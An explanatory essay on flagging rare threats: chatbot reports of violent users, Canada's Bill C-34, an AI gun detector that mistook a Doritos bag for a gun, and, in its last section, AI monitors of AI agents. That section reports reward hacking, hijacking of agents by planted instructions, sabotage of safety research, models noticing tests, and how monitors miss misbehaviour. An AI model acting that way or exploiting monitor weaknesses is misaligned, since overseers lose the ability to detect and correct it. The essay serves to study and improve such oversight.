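When a threat assessment team receives a report about someone, it tries to find out whom they might attack, how and when, and whether they have a weapon or have tried to get one. It also asks about grievances, earlier violence, suicidal thoughts and anyone the person has confided in. The assessors can interview the person, the family and the intended victim, then check the answers against school, medical or police records where the law allows. A reviewer at a chatbot company sees only what the person typed, some of which may be invented.

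Assessors also distinguish making a threat from posing one. Robert Fein and Bryan Vossekuil drew this distinction in a 1999 US Secret Service study of 83 people who had attacked prominent Americans or come close to doing so. Fewer than one in ten had communicated a direct threat to the target or the police. Screening for explicit threats would miss such people unless they were more open with a chatbot, and it would flag many others who don't mean the threats they make.

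Few people who make threats carry them out, even in cases serious enough to reach a threat assessment team. Dewey Cornell and colleagues at the University of Virginia tested an assessment method in 35 schools, where teams handled 188 threats in a school year. The teams judged about 70 percent of the threats to be transient, such as an outburst that a pupil soon took back. The researchers learned of no pupil who carried out the threatened violence. Cornell's group later studied 1,865 cases from 785 Virginia schools and found that pupils had carried out around 1 percent of the threats.

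These results are encouraging, but they can't show how much violence the teams prevented. Most of the threats might not have led to violence anyway, and researchers couldn't leave alarming threats unexamined to create a comparison group. With 188 cases, by the rule of three, the true rate could be as high as 1.6 percent, and a shooting at these schools that year was unlikely even without the method.

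The studies suggest a better response to an uncertain report than an arrest. A school team can talk to a pupil, call the parents, ask about guns and arrange counseling, and most pupils stay in school. If a chatbot company could send its less certain cases to a team like this, a false alarm would do less harm and the company could reasonably set a lower threshold for reporting. Adults outside schools and workplaces often have no such team, so reports about them go to the police.

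### Should the law require reports?

The case for compulsory reporting is based on a rule from medicine. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), California's highest court held that a therapist who finds that a patient poses a serious danger to someone has a duty to take reasonable care to protect that person. Many American states have adopted some version of this duty. A company whose employees have read a plan for a shooting seems to be in a similar position. It also has a commercial reason to avoid the publicity that a report might bring. Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024, told NPR that the only people looking at the safety systems "are the same people who make money from it".

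The lives at stake can also justify many false reports. If one report in 100 prevented an attack that would have killed eight people, most of the public would probably accept 99 needless police visits if they were calm and ended with an apology. But some visits would not be calm. An armed officer at the door can endanger someone who is suicidal or psychotic, and an arrested person can lose their job before anyone has established what they meant.

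If the law penalized companies for failing to report but not for reporting too much, they would have good reason to send the police everything. In the hypothetical, that would mean 80,000 names for 72 attackers. Spending two days on each name would take the police about 640 person-years, and a serious report could easily wait behind hundreds of harmless ones.

Supporters can reply that American companies already have to report apparent child sexual abuse material they find, and OpenAI files more than 100,000 such reports in six months. An investigator can confirm a prohibited image by looking at it, but a description of a future shooting may be a plan, a fantasy or a draft of a screenplay.

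Privacy advocates object to the effect on users who pose no threat. Neilson argues in *Bill C-34's AI provisions put privacy and access to information at risk* that Canadians would have to act as though somebody were monitoring their conversations with AI, and that companies would err on the side of caution, to their users' detriment. People in distress may be harmed most. Someone who has frightening thoughts about hurting a relative, but would never act on them, might stop mentioning those thoughts to a chatbot that could have steered them toward help.

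Therapy provides some evidence of such an effect. In 2014, the economist Griffin Edwards compared American states and estimated that laws requiring therapists to warn about dangerous patients had raised homicides by about 5 percent. Patients may have stopped confiding in their therapists, or therapists may have avoided the subject of violence. This is weak evidence about chatbots, because it is a single study of a different setting and states that passed such laws may have differed in other ways. It does show that a duty to warn could cause deaths as well as prevent them. Compulsory reporting might also lead more careful attackers to use models they can run at home, leaving companies to report people who did not think they had anything to hide.

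### Canada's Bill C-34

The Tumbler Ridge shooting has shaped a bill now before Canada's Parliament. In *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act*, a McGill University memo from two weeks after the shooting, Owen and Hayes (2026) urged ministers to bring chatbots under a planned online harms law. In a Government of British Columbia (2026) statement, the province's attorney general also called for "clear reporting thresholds" for all AI companies across Canada.

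Canada's federal government has proposed Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act. When a user expresses an intention to hurt others, a chatbot service would have to interrupt the conversation, direct the user to support services and provide contact with a human (Government of Canada's *Highlights from Bill C-34, the proposed Safe Social Media Act*). A new Digital Safety Commission would issue guidelines on when services should notify the RCMP about signs that someone will kill or seriously harm another person. Services would also have to be open about their reporting thresholds in a crisis (Digital Watch's *Canada introduces Safe Social Media Act targeting online harms and AI chatbots*).

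In early December 2026, the House of Commons heritage committee was holding hearings on the bill. The minister responsible, Marc Miller, cited Tumbler Ridge when he defended the bill there, according to MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026). One witness, the law professor Michael Geist, raised concerns about how many issues the bill leaves to later regulation (Geist, *Fixing the Safe Social Media Act*, 2026). The bill would leave the threshold for calling the police to guidelines set by the commission.

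Disclosing thresholds would help users understand what might lead a company to report them, but it would not show how often the reports were right. To measure that, the commission would need counts of flags, reviews and referrals, and the police would have to tell it what they found. The government's published highlights do not include a duty to collect those findings.

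## Security agents that act on alerts, and the people who check them

At a chatbot company, a human reviewer reads a flagged conversation before anyone calls the police. Security camera companies now advertise software that could skip human review. Whether the software should skip it depends on how much harm a mistake would do and how well human reviewers do their job.

### What agentic security means

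An ordinary camera system sends an alert for someone to review, while a security agent can also respond to it. The agent uses a model that interprets both images and text to analyze the video, compare it with other information and judge whether the situation calls for a response. It may then open an incident file, warn the person over a loudspeaker, send a guard or call the police. For example, if a man is standing at a loading dock at 2 a.m., the agent could check whether he used an employee badge, then either close the case or tell him to leave.

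The trade press calls the use of AI agents to act on alerts "agentic physical security". Lasky (2026), in *Security Will Be Agentic*, presents the views of Vikesh Khanna, technology chief at the camera software company Ambient.ai, on moving AI from generating alerts to reasoning about context and assessing threats. Rothman (2026), in *The Machine That Watches Everything*, writes that the company's platform "thinks like a security operator". Both articles describe what a vendor says its product can do. There appears to be no public, independent figure for how often such an agent is right. Carnevale (2026), in *AI in Security*, advises buyers to look for capability rather than theater.

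The systems with a public record are simpler. Camera trailers in parking lots play warnings automatically, and gun detectors like the one in Baltimore County's schools send pictures to people who decide what to do. It is unclear whether any customer lets an agent summon armed police without a person reviewing the alert first. To find out whether that was safe, a buyer would need to run planted tests and count false calls over months of normal activity.

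### When acting on a flag is worthwhile

Suppose a flagged person is a threat with probability p. Acting against a harmless person costs C, and acting against a real attacker averts harm H. Acting does more good than harm on average if

p × H > (1 − p) × C

which rearranges to

p > C / (C + H)

If a wrongful stop does 1 unit of harm and an attack does 10,000, a stop is justified only when the chance that the person is an attacker exceeds 1 in 10,001. In the earlier example of 100 attackers among 100 million people, about one flag in 10,100 was correct, which is slightly below that cutoff. Stopping everyone flagged would avert 99 attacks, or 990,000 units of harm, but the 999,999 wrongful stops would do slightly more harm than that. If an attack does 100,000 units of harm instead, the same stops avert ten times as much harm, far more than they cause.

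A flag that is almost always wrong can therefore still justify some action. But whether it does depends heavily on numbers that nobody knows to within a factor of ten, including the number of attackers. The rule is better for rejecting clearly bad policies than for settling close calls.

#### Milder and harsher responses

An agent usually has several possible responses, each with its own cutoff. The table uses invented success rates and harm values, with an attack set at 10,000 and a wrongful search at 1.

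| Response | Cost if the person is harmless | Attacks it prevents | Cutoff compared with doing nothing | Cutoff compared with the next milder response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask a question | 0.05 | 30% | 1 in 60,000 | 1 in 60,000 |
| Search | 1 | 80% | 1 in 8,000 | 1 in 5,300 |
| Armed stop | 50 | 90% | 1 in 181 | 1 in 21 |

The last column applies when a milder response is available. A search already prevents most attacks, and an armed stop prevents only another 10 percent at an extra cost of 49, so it is worth choosing over a search only if the chance of a threat is at least nearly 5 percent. If the only alternative is doing nothing, the threshold is 1 in 181. A flag that is right once in 10,100 times is enough to justify questioning someone, but not searching them.

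A second look at the video can help only by changing what happens next. Suppose a reviewer checks every flag in the 100-million example and refers 90 percent of the flagged attackers and 1.8 percent of the flagged harmless people to guards. Suppose also that guards stop only the people referred to them, and that stopping an attacker always prevents the attack. They then avert about 89 attacks, a benefit equal to the harm of 891,000 wrongful stops, while making 18,000 wrongful stops. The program now does more good than harm as long as each review is less than 0.87 times as burdensome as a wrongful stop. Even a poor reviewer who refers half of the harmless people would make the program worthwhile if reviews were a small enough burden.

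#### Where the rule can mislead

The harm averted, H, is the harm of an attack multiplied by how much acting reduces the chance of the attack. If the harm of an attack is 100,000 but a police visit prevents only one attack in ten, then H is 10,000 and the flag fails again. This is a realistic concern, since police had visited the Tumbler Ridge attacker's home many times. A response can also make things worse, for instance by provoking someone who had not decided whether to attack.

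Any threshold for acting on an alert implicitly weighs wrongful stops against a massacre. US regulators value preventing a death through a safety rule at roughly $13 million, which puts an attack that kills eight people at about $100 million. If such an attack counts as 10,000 times as bad as a wrongful stop, the stop is valued at about $10,000. That seems too much for a polite question and may be too little for a boy whom police handcuff at gunpoint. Deaths can also be compared directly, without dollar values. If one armed stop in 100,000 killed somebody, a million such stops would kill about ten people.

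The rule also adds up harms without regard to who bears them, so a thousand people wrongly searched once each count the same as one person wrongly searched a thousand times. And it treats the last stop as no more harmful than the first, which is false once the police are too busy to answer other calls.

The law doesn't follow this arithmetic either. Lungu and Johnson point out in Route Fifty that courts use formal standards of proof that depend on the stakes. In civil cases, a claim must usually be more likely true than not, which matches the cost rule when both kinds of mistake are equally bad. If proof beyond reasonable doubt means 95 percent certainty, a wrongful conviction counts as 19 times worse than a wrongful acquittal. An American police officer who stops someone on the street needs reasonable suspicion of that particular person, and it is hard to imagine a judge accepting odds of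 1 in 10,000. Officers at airport checkpoints, however, can search everybody.

### People miss what they rarely see

The usual safeguard is to have a human check each alert, but people are worse at finding things they rarely see. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered images, a rough imitation of baggage screening. The volunteers missed 7 percent of the tools when half of the images contained one, 16 percent when one image in ten did, and 30 percent when one in 100 did.

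Some of these misses happened because people who had answered "no" many times in a row answered too fast. When another experiment let people correct their last response, they caught their mistakes. This correction option worked less well in later experiments with simulated baggage, where people still missed many rare targets.

*The Ultra-Rare-Item Effect* analyzed a much larger dataset of millions of luggage searches by players of the smartphone game Airport Scanner. Thirty of the game's 78 illegal items each appeared less than 0.15 percent of the time, and players spotted them only 27 percent of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. They spotted 92 percent of the items that appeared more than 1 percent of the time. Players have little at stake and get less practice at recognizing rare items, so it's unclear from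 the game whether they miss these items because of inattention or unfamiliarity.

Professionals also miss more targets when targets are rare. *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases* describes a study in which researchers added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal work over nine months. The radiologists missed 30 percent of the cancers. When six radiologists read the same 100 cases in a session where half had cancer, they missed about 12 percent. This is strong evidence because the images were the same in both settings and the first readings were part of real medical care.

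Cox (2026), in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, notes that when targets are rare, searchers typically raise fewer false alarms but also miss a larger share of the targets. They seem to demand stronger evidence before reporting a target, and to give up sooner when they find nothing.

Vague categories can produce the opposite error. In 2018, David Levari and colleagues showed people dots that ranged from very purple to very blue and asked which were blue. As blue dots became rare, people began to call purple dots blue. People also began to see neutral faces as threatening when threatening faces became rare. So although guards may miss more guns as guns become rarer, they may find just as many "suspicious people" as before in a harmless crowd.

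If a detector catches 90 percent of guns and its human reviewer misses 30 percent of those, the two together catch only 63 percent. That figure may be too low for gun alerts, since the software shows the reviewer where to look, although reviewers who get such help have a different weakness.

### Trusting the software too much or too little

In 1999, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had students monitor gauges in a simulated flight. Some had a computer aid that told them, usually correctly, when a gauge needed attention. When it failed to prompt them, students with the aid responded correctly 59 percent of the time, compared with 97 percent for students without it. Students also followed wrong advice from the aid when the gauges contradicted it, although they had learned that the gauges were always reliable.

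Experience only partly protects people from following wrong AI suggestions. In 2023, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists mammograms with a suggested rating that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced group gave the correct rating about 80 percent of the time when the suggestion was correct and 20 percent when it was wrong. For the most experienced group, the figures were 82 and 46 percent.

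In a 2016 test that was closer to a security emergency, Paul Robinette and colleagues had a robot guide 26 people to a meeting room. They then set off a fire alarm and filled the hallway with artificial smoke. All 26 people followed the robot toward an unfamiliar exit, though half had just watched it make mistakes on the way to the room. The result suggests that people under pressure may not question a machine, although some participants may have guessed that the emergency was staged.

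Frequent false alarms can instead teach people to ignore a system. James Bliss and colleagues found in 1995 that about 90 percent of volunteers responded to alarms roughly as often as the alarms were real. If gun-alert reviewers did the same, and only one alert in 100 showed a gun, they would ignore nearly all alerts, including nearly all the real ones. A reviewer who sees alerts every week may become too dismissive, while someone who rarely gets one may take it too seriously.

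### The bag of chips in Baltimore County

The school district in Baltimore County, Maryland, uses Omnilert's gun detector under a three-year, $2.6 million contract that ends in 2027, according to The Baltimore Banner. On the evening of October 20, 2025, Taki Allen and three other football players were waiting outside Kenwood High School for a ride home when the system misidentified Allen's bag of Doritos as a gun.

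Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) gives the official timeline. The alert went out at 7:04 p.m. By 7:06, two school safety officials and a member of the county police department had reviewed and canceled it. Under the district's procedure, the cancellation should have ended the matter, since other staff receive alerts only for information. But at 7:17 the school's principal reported the alert to the school's police officer, who called the local precinct because it was after hours. The first patrol officer arrived at 7:23, responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon.

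The four students sued Omnilert, the county, the school board and individual officials on November 17, 2026. According to their complaint, as summarized in Bot Mutiny's *Omnilert Sued Over AI Gun Alert on Doritos Bag* (2026), at least six police cars arrived, and many officers had their guns drawn. The officers allegedly ordered the students to their knees, then handcuffed and searched them. One corporal said, according to the complaint, "hey, thanks for not running away, that would have been a real problem". No court has yet ruled on these claims.

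#### How a canceled alert reached the police

Maryland's Inspector General for Education investigated the incident. The Banner reports that the principal opened the alert in a text message, followed a link to the video and enlarged the picture. Investigators thought someone zooming in on a phone could easily overlook the text message canceling the alert. The principal told them she noticed the cancellation only after she had tried to reach safety staff and the police had cleared the grounds.

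She also seems to have had doubts. Her text to the school's police officer reportedly described the object as "maybe not" a gun (Bureau of AI's *Canceled AI Gun Alert Still Brought Armed Police*). By the time the precinct sent cars, that uncertainty was gone and the report was of a person with a weapon. The lawsuit alleges that none of the responding officers had looked at the footage. Body camera video shows them questioning the alert afterward (WMAR's *Body cam footage shows officers second guessing AI alert*).

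Fifteen people received the alert, ten of them from the police department. If any of them can summon officers, each additional recipient adds another chance of a mistake. If each recipient had a 1 in 1,000 chance of passing on a canceled alert by mistake, 1,000 canceled alerts would lead to about 15 needless calls to the police. The inspector general advised the district to review how many people get alerts, have staff use Omnilert's app instead of text messages, and train staff twice a year. District staff said principals had received training before the system went live, but they gave investigators no attendance records to confirm it.

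Bureau of AI argues that human review worked in this case and that the failure came later, because the cancellation was not binding. That is true of the district's reviewers, who needed no more than two minutes. But the complaint alleges that Omnilert's review team had already looked at the picture, missed the mistake and forwarded the alert.

#### What 90 percent confidence meant

The complaint alleges that the system identified the bag as a gun with 90 percent confidence. Yet the inspector general found that fewer than 1 percent of the district's thousands of alerts required a call to the police. With the costs in the table above, an agent applying the cost rule would order an armed stop at once if it used 90 percent, but not if it used 1 percent. An agent should therefore not act on such scores until somebody has checked them against real outcomes.

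The two figures do not completely contradict each other, because the 1 percent covers all alerts, and those with high scores may be right more often. The lawsuit counts every alert that required no police response as a false positive, but a correct alert about a police officer's holstered pistol would not require a response either. The district says it has shown a county councilman examples in which Omnilert helped prevent bad outcomes, but it doesn't say in its statement how many or what they were.

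Omnilert called the alert a "false positive" but said the system had responded as designed, according to the Baltimore Sun (2025). This is a fair description if the system is designed to flag anything that might be a gun and leave the decision to people. Whether the product is safe then depends on how well those people decide.

The inspector general found that the system "did not show any bias" because it analyzes objects and movement instead of race or gender. Allen, who is Black, was holding something near his hip at an angle, and the investigators said his hand position triggered the alert. His grandfather still believes that race played a part and doubts the principal would have called the police about white students. Software that receives no information about race can still make more mistakes about some groups, for instance if it works poorly on dark skin in bad light. Testing for this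 would require counting false alerts by group. A finding about the software also can't show whether people reacted to the picture differently because of who was in it.

A few weeks later, an Omnilert alert brought police to Parkville High School in the same county. Students had to move while officers searched the building, and the officers found no weapon (WMAR's *AI gun detection system prompts false alarm at Baltimore County high school*).

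### Letting software decide

Speed is the best argument for letting an agent act alone. In an FBI study of active shooter incidents between 2000 and 2013, 23 of the 63 attacks with a known duration ended within two minutes. A human review as fast as the one in Baltimore County could use up all of that time. But police took six minutes to reach Kenwood after the principal's report, so even an instant call would often be too late. An agent could gain most of the available time by locking an outside door or alerting staff while a human decides whether to call the police. A needless lockdown frightens children, but without the risk that armed officers will point guns at them.

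Software is also more consistent than people. Its performance doesn't decline after 500 false alarms, and it could withhold a picture once a reviewer has canceled the alert. But if it misreads a common object, it will make the same mistake in all 165 of the district's schools, whereas 165 principals would make different errors.

Automated second checks take little effort to run, and the arithmetic above shows that even a mediocre one can be worthwhile. Like any follow-up test, they would be most useful if they drew on new evidence, such as earlier footage from Kenwood that might have shown Allen eating from the bag.

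A human reviewer can know things that no camera shows, such as that football practice has just ended, and can phone a coach to check or answer to a court for the decision. These advantages disappear if the reviewer approves whatever the software sends. Reviewers may also face lopsided incentives, because someone who dismisses an alert about a real gun will be blamed for years, while a false alarm mostly harms whoever the police stop.

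The evidence supports letting security agents take mild, easily reversed steps automatically, but requiring a human decision before armed officers are sent. This assumes that the software's alerts are as unreliable as the ones in Baltimore County. If half of an agent's gun alerts proved correct in independent tests, waiting for a human could cause more deaths than it prevented.

### Which safeguards have been tested

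Practice with frequent targets is one of the best-supported ways to help people detect rare threats. In a 2013 study by Wolfe and colleagues, 125 newly trained airport security officers searched simulated bags, few of which contained a threat, and then a set in which half did, with feedback on every answer. When threats became rare again, the officers detected more of them than they had at the start. They had also become more willing to report a threat, so part of the gain probably came with more false alarms. Airports already insert images of fictional weapons into real X-rays, and a company that reviews gun alerts could do the same with staged pictures.

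Skitka's group tested several remedies for undue trust in a computer aid. Students who knew they would have to answer for the accuracy of their decisions made fewer errors. Teaching people about the problem made them less likely to follow wrong advice, but no better at noticing what the aid had missed. Working in pairs did not reduce either error. A rule that two people must approve each alert may therefore achieve little if both see the same picture and the same confidence score.

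The safeguards that would have mattered most at Kenwood seem to be untested. *Omnilert Litigation*, a page by the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, which represents the students, proposes that dispatch systems log cancellations automatically. It also proposes that dispatchers check an alert's status before sending anyone and tell officers when a call began with an AI alert. These steps are cheap and sensible, and a district could test them in an afternoon by sending a fake alert, canceling it and seeing whether a second person can still get a car dispatched.

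The Maryland Center for School Safety's *MCSS Interim Report 2025* (2025) describes a broader two-year state study of ways to detect deadly weapons in middle and high schools and report them quickly to the police. The first year was spent documenting which systems schools use. The center's published reports will leave out specific information about individual schools and districts, so they will not show parents in Baltimore County how often their district's system is wrong.

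## AI systems that monitor other AI systems

An AI agent that writes software or runs experiments may take thousands of steps with no person watching. AI companies check these agents with AI monitors, which look for misbehavior such as cheating on a test, exceeding permissions or obeying instructions an outsider has planted. If nearly all runs (attempts by an agent at a task) are harmless, most of a monitor's flags can be false alarms, as when an agency screens travelers. But a company can test a monitor in ways an airport can't test its officers.

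### What monitors read

The simplest monitors read an agent's actions, such as the commands it runs and the files it opens. These actions don't always reveal the agent's purpose. For example, an agent that deletes a folder may be clearing space or removing evidence.

Many models also write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they act. A monitor can search this text for a plan to cheat, but this works only if the model writes the plan down. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* reports that OpenAI found "a substantial decrease" in how well monitors can use the chain of thought of its GPT-6 Astra model. According to the news site Transformer, Tomek Korbak, then a safety researcher at OpenAI, said that this kind of monitoring "has no good substitute now".

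A monitor can also read a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) describes small classifiers, called probes, that use activations to detect reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing what its developers wanted. Goodfire, which sells tools for interpreting AI models, used simple synthetic coding examples to find a direction in the activations that accompanies cheating. Researchers find such a direction by subtracting the average activations without cheating from the average with it. The probe gives a run a higher score the further its activations lie in that direction. Goodfire says its probes caught cases that models reading the chain of thought had missed.

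A reviewer cannot tell from a probe's score what the model was doing. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a way to translate activations into English. One copy of a model turns an activation into a description, and another tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training rewards accurate rebuilding, so the description has to carry information about the activation, but training does not directly reward the description for being true. Researchers at Anthropic used the method when they audited Claude Opus 4.6 and found cases in which the model believed it was being tested but had not said so in writing.

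### How a flag reaches a person

In March 2026, OpenAI used GPT-5.4 Thinking to monitor its internal coding agents. After each session ended, the model examined the agent's actions and reasoning and sent suspicious cases to human reviewers, according to *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026).

By October, OpenAI had a more elaborate system. *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists four automated layers (activation probes, a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent and an automated investigation), followed by a human response. OpenAI tests the system on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, and audits current internal traffic. The system now monitors every evaluation of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra, and every training run in which such models learn by trial and reward. It did not cover those training runs when researchers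 from METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, began testing it that summer.

Each layer of monitoring can drop a real case. If each of four layers forwarded 95 percent of the bad runs it received, people would see only about 81 percent of all bad runs. A company that tests only whether the first layer flags a simulated attack will therefore overestimate how many attacks its staff would hear about.

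### Tests that correct for rarity

Most tests of monitors contain far more misbehavior than a company would expect in ordinary use. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez V. and Shahraki, 2026) reviewed eleven evaluations of software for detecting compromised or abnormal agents. Attacks or anomalies made up between 16 and 86 percent of the test cases, and no evaluation varied that share.

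#### Hijacked agents

An attacker can hijack an agent by planting instructions in something it will read, such as an email. Abbasi and colleagues tested detectors on 12,536 synthetic records of agents doing email, banking, web, coding and medical tasks. One detector used counts of the agent's calls to each tool and ten other features, such as the length of the run, and had an AUC of 0.879. The researchers set its threshold to catch 80 percent of the attacks in the training data. On new runs, it caught 77 percent of attacks and flagged 19 percent of harmless runs.

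At those rates, if attackers had hijacked 2 percent of runs, 7.6 percent of flags would be correct, or about one in 13. If they had hijacked 0.1 percent of runs, 0.4 percent of flags would be correct, or one in 250.

Precision also depends on the kind of harmless runs in the test. The detector flagged 12 percent of ordinary runs but 39 percent of harmless runs that were hard to tell from attacks. With 2 percent of runs hijacked, its precision would be 11.7 percent if all the harmless runs were ordinary and 3.9 percent if they were all difficult ones. A company whose staff often give agents unusual tasks should expect precision closer to 3.9 percent.

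Detectors that Abbasi and colleagues trained on these records did no better than chance on AgentDojo, a second collection of agent runs. Some had probably learned quirks of the data. In AgentDojo, for instance, five fixed phrases appear in nearly every successful attack and in no harmless run, so a detector could score almost perfectly by checking for those phrases.

AlignmentCheck, a monitor from Meta, worked on both collections. It uses a language model to judge whether each action serves the user's request. With Claude Sonnet 5.5, it caught 88 percent of the hijacked runs in AgentDojo and flagged 3.8 percent of the harmless ones. If 2 percent of runs were hijacked, its precision would be 32 percent. That estimate is based on only about 15 false flags in 392 harmless runs, so precision could plausibly be anywhere from 20 to 59 percent. On the synthetic records, the same monitor flagged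 31 percent of harmless runs, and its precision would be only 5 percent.

#### Sabotaged research

A misaligned AI system, one that pursues goals its developers did not intend, might secretly sabotage AI safety research. In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research*, Shenoy, Zang and colleagues (2026) tested whether people could detect such sabotage. A human researcher played the AI system and worked on ten new research questions, producing ten honest projects and twelve sabotaged ones. In one sabotaged project, the researcher left out a step needed to install a hidden behavior in a model, which led to a false negative result.

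Twenty-five auditors carried out 104 audits. They had 90 minutes for each one and could read the full record, rerun the code and use AI assistants. A project counted as flagged if the auditor thought it was at least 50 percent likely to be sabotaged. Auditors flagged the project in 30 of 55 audits of sabotaged projects and 17 of 49 audits of honest ones. Their AUC was 0.59, which is not reliably better than guessing. If 1 percent of projects were sabotaged, only 1.6 percent of the projects they flagged would be sabotaged.

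The best AI auditors scored higher than the human auditors, with AUCs of 0.74 for GPT-6 Astra and 0.73 for Claude Fable 5.1, although the AI auditors could not run experiments. With only 22 projects, that lead could be due to chance. One person also carried out all the sabotage, and already knew the honest result of each experiment. A real AI saboteur might lack that advantage but have others, such as working faster than any auditor can read.

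#### Predicting what an agent will do

Of these tests, *PreAct-Bench* (2026) most closely resembles predicting an attack by a person. The monitor sees only the steps before an agent's first openly unethical act and must predict whether that act is coming. In one example, an agent publishes university admissions criteria, adjusts their weights and discusses which applicants suit which professors. Each step looks legitimate, but together they prepare the way for favoritism.

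The benchmark has 1,000 short runs, half of them harmless. Precision, the share of flags that are correct, is calculated as if 8 percent of runs were unethical. This figure comes from the share of malicious requests that users send to chatbots, and models may misbehave at a different rate. GPT-5.4 missed 31 percent of the unethical runs, but all of its flags were correct. Gemma3-27B, a smaller model from Google, missed only 14 percent, but just 35 percent of its flags would be correct. No model met the benchmark's standard of missing at most 25 percent of unethical runs with at least 70 percent precision.

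A monitor with perfect precision on this test may not be useful when misbehavior is rarer. By the rule of three, a monitor with no false alarms on 500 harmless runs could have a false positive rate of 0.6 percent. At that rate, GPT-5.4's precision could be as low as 10 percent if one run in 1,000 were unethical. GPT-5-mini wrote all of the test runs, and real misconduct may look different.

#### Misses and false alarms

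*AutoMonitor-Bench* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 models as monitors on 3,010 answers and runs, pairing each case of misbehavior with a harmless response to the same task. The cases included insecure code, flattery and attempts to game an evaluation. Miss rates ranged from under 10 percent to about 70 percent. Models that missed less tended to raise more false alarms, with a correlation of −0.54 between the two rates. Asking a monitor to quote evidence helped it catch open violations of safety rules but also led it to flag many more harmless answers. Most of the models tested were inexpensive, so stronger ones may do better.

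Yang and colleagues also trained a small model to spot insecure code and other overt violations in programming tasks. On new examples of the same kind, its miss rate fell from 59 percent to zero, with a false alarm rate of 3 percent.

The table applies Bayes' rule to the error rates from these studies, assuming that they stay the same as misbehavior becomes rarer.

| Monitor | Sensitivity | False positive rate | Precision if half of runs are bad | If 2% are bad | If 0.1% are bad |
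|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool-use detector, synthetic records (Abbasi and colleagues) | 77% | 19% | 80% | 8% | 0.4% |
| AlignmentCheck with Claude, AgentDojo (Abbasi and colleagues) | 88% | 4% | 96% | 32% | 2% |
| Human auditors of research (Shenoy and colleagues) | 55% | 35% | 61% | 3% | 0.2% |
| Gemma3-27B (*PreAct-Bench*) | 86% | 14% | 86% | 11% | 0.6% |
| Model trained on insecure code (Yang and colleagues) | 100% | 3% | 97% | 40% | 3% |

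### Where monitoring agents is like screening people

Developers have few confirmed cases of serious misbehavior to learn from. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, published in September 2026, came with six reports of unexpected or concerning behavior from the previous six months. Developers can write artificial examples, but a monitor trained on them may learn only the kinds of misconduct the developers thought of. After Yang and colleagues trained their model to catch violations in code, it missed 86 percent of attempts to game an evaluation in coding tasks, up from 49 percent. Jonas and Harper made a similar objection to predicting terrorism from a handful of past plots.

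New abilities can also bring new kinds of failure. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes a model that could work on a task for a long time. When staff began using it, the model failed in ways OpenAI's earlier tests had not covered. OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests and added monitoring of whole runs before restoring limited access.

Companies also rely on proxy outcomes, as TSA did when it counted arrests instead of terrorists. OpenAI reported that in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehavior as the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra may well behave better, but if most flags were false, the drop could mean mainly that its harmless work looks less suspicious. Astra could also have misbehaved just as often but written less about it. To tell these explanations apart,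 OpenAI would need to check a sample of flagged and unflagged runs from both models.

Models may also behave differently when they recognize a test. Transformer reported that Astra wrote about being evaluated much more often than Sol did, which makes it harder to tell whether good results reflect how the model behaves elsewhere. Passengers may also act differently in front of an officer, but a model may have seen thousands of tests during training. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists simulated deployment and monitoring of real use alongside fixed tests, and these two methods could reduce the problem.

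### Where the comparison fails

#### Records and harmless examples

A company can record every command an AI agent runs, while a police camera records a passer-by for a few seconds. When investigators find a new kind of misconduct, they can search old records for earlier cases and learn what the monitor missed. But reading so much text is expensive. According to *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026), METR spent roughly $400,000 on AI models to help it investigate a single incident at OpenAI, which involved about 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million file fragments. METR's own report described the AI agents that helped with the analysis as often unreliable.

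Harmless runs are also plentiful, so a company can measure a very low false positive rate. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, show how to use such runs to set a threshold. The company chooses the highest false positive rate it will accept and tries different thresholds on n runs that it knows are harmless. If a threshold produces k false alarms, the company can use it only when

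(k + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ highest acceptable rate

The method picks the threshold that catches the most misbehavior among those that pass. The extra 1 in the formula allows for the limited number of runs. Nineteen harmless runs without a false alarm would be enough for a limit of 5 percent, but a limit of one in a million requires 999,999. The method controls the false positive rate on average over possible sets of test runs. To be 95 percent confident that one particular threshold meets the one-in-a-million limit, a developer would still need about 3 million such runs, by the rule of three. A large AI company could collect that many far more easily than an airport could.

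The guarantee covers only false alarms, and a monitor with a weak signal will still miss many harmful cases. Schirmer and colleagues detected harmful text very well in one dataset, using a classifier trained for the purpose, but in another dataset a general-purpose safety model caught fewer than 80 percent of harmful conversations. The runs used to set the threshold must also resemble the runs the monitor will check later. When Abbasi and colleagues hid the names of all the tools from their detector, as if every tool were new, its false positive rate rose from 19 to 66 percent. A company that gives its agents new tools may therefore need to set the threshold again.

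#### Planted cases and repeated runs

A company can plant known misbehavior, as Shenoy and colleagues did, and count how much of it the monitor catches. This gives a direct estimate of sensitivity, which agencies that screen the public rarely have. Planted cases are most useful when different people or models create them without seeing the monitor's training data. Otherwise, a monitor may score well by recognizing the same few phrases, as in AgentDojo.

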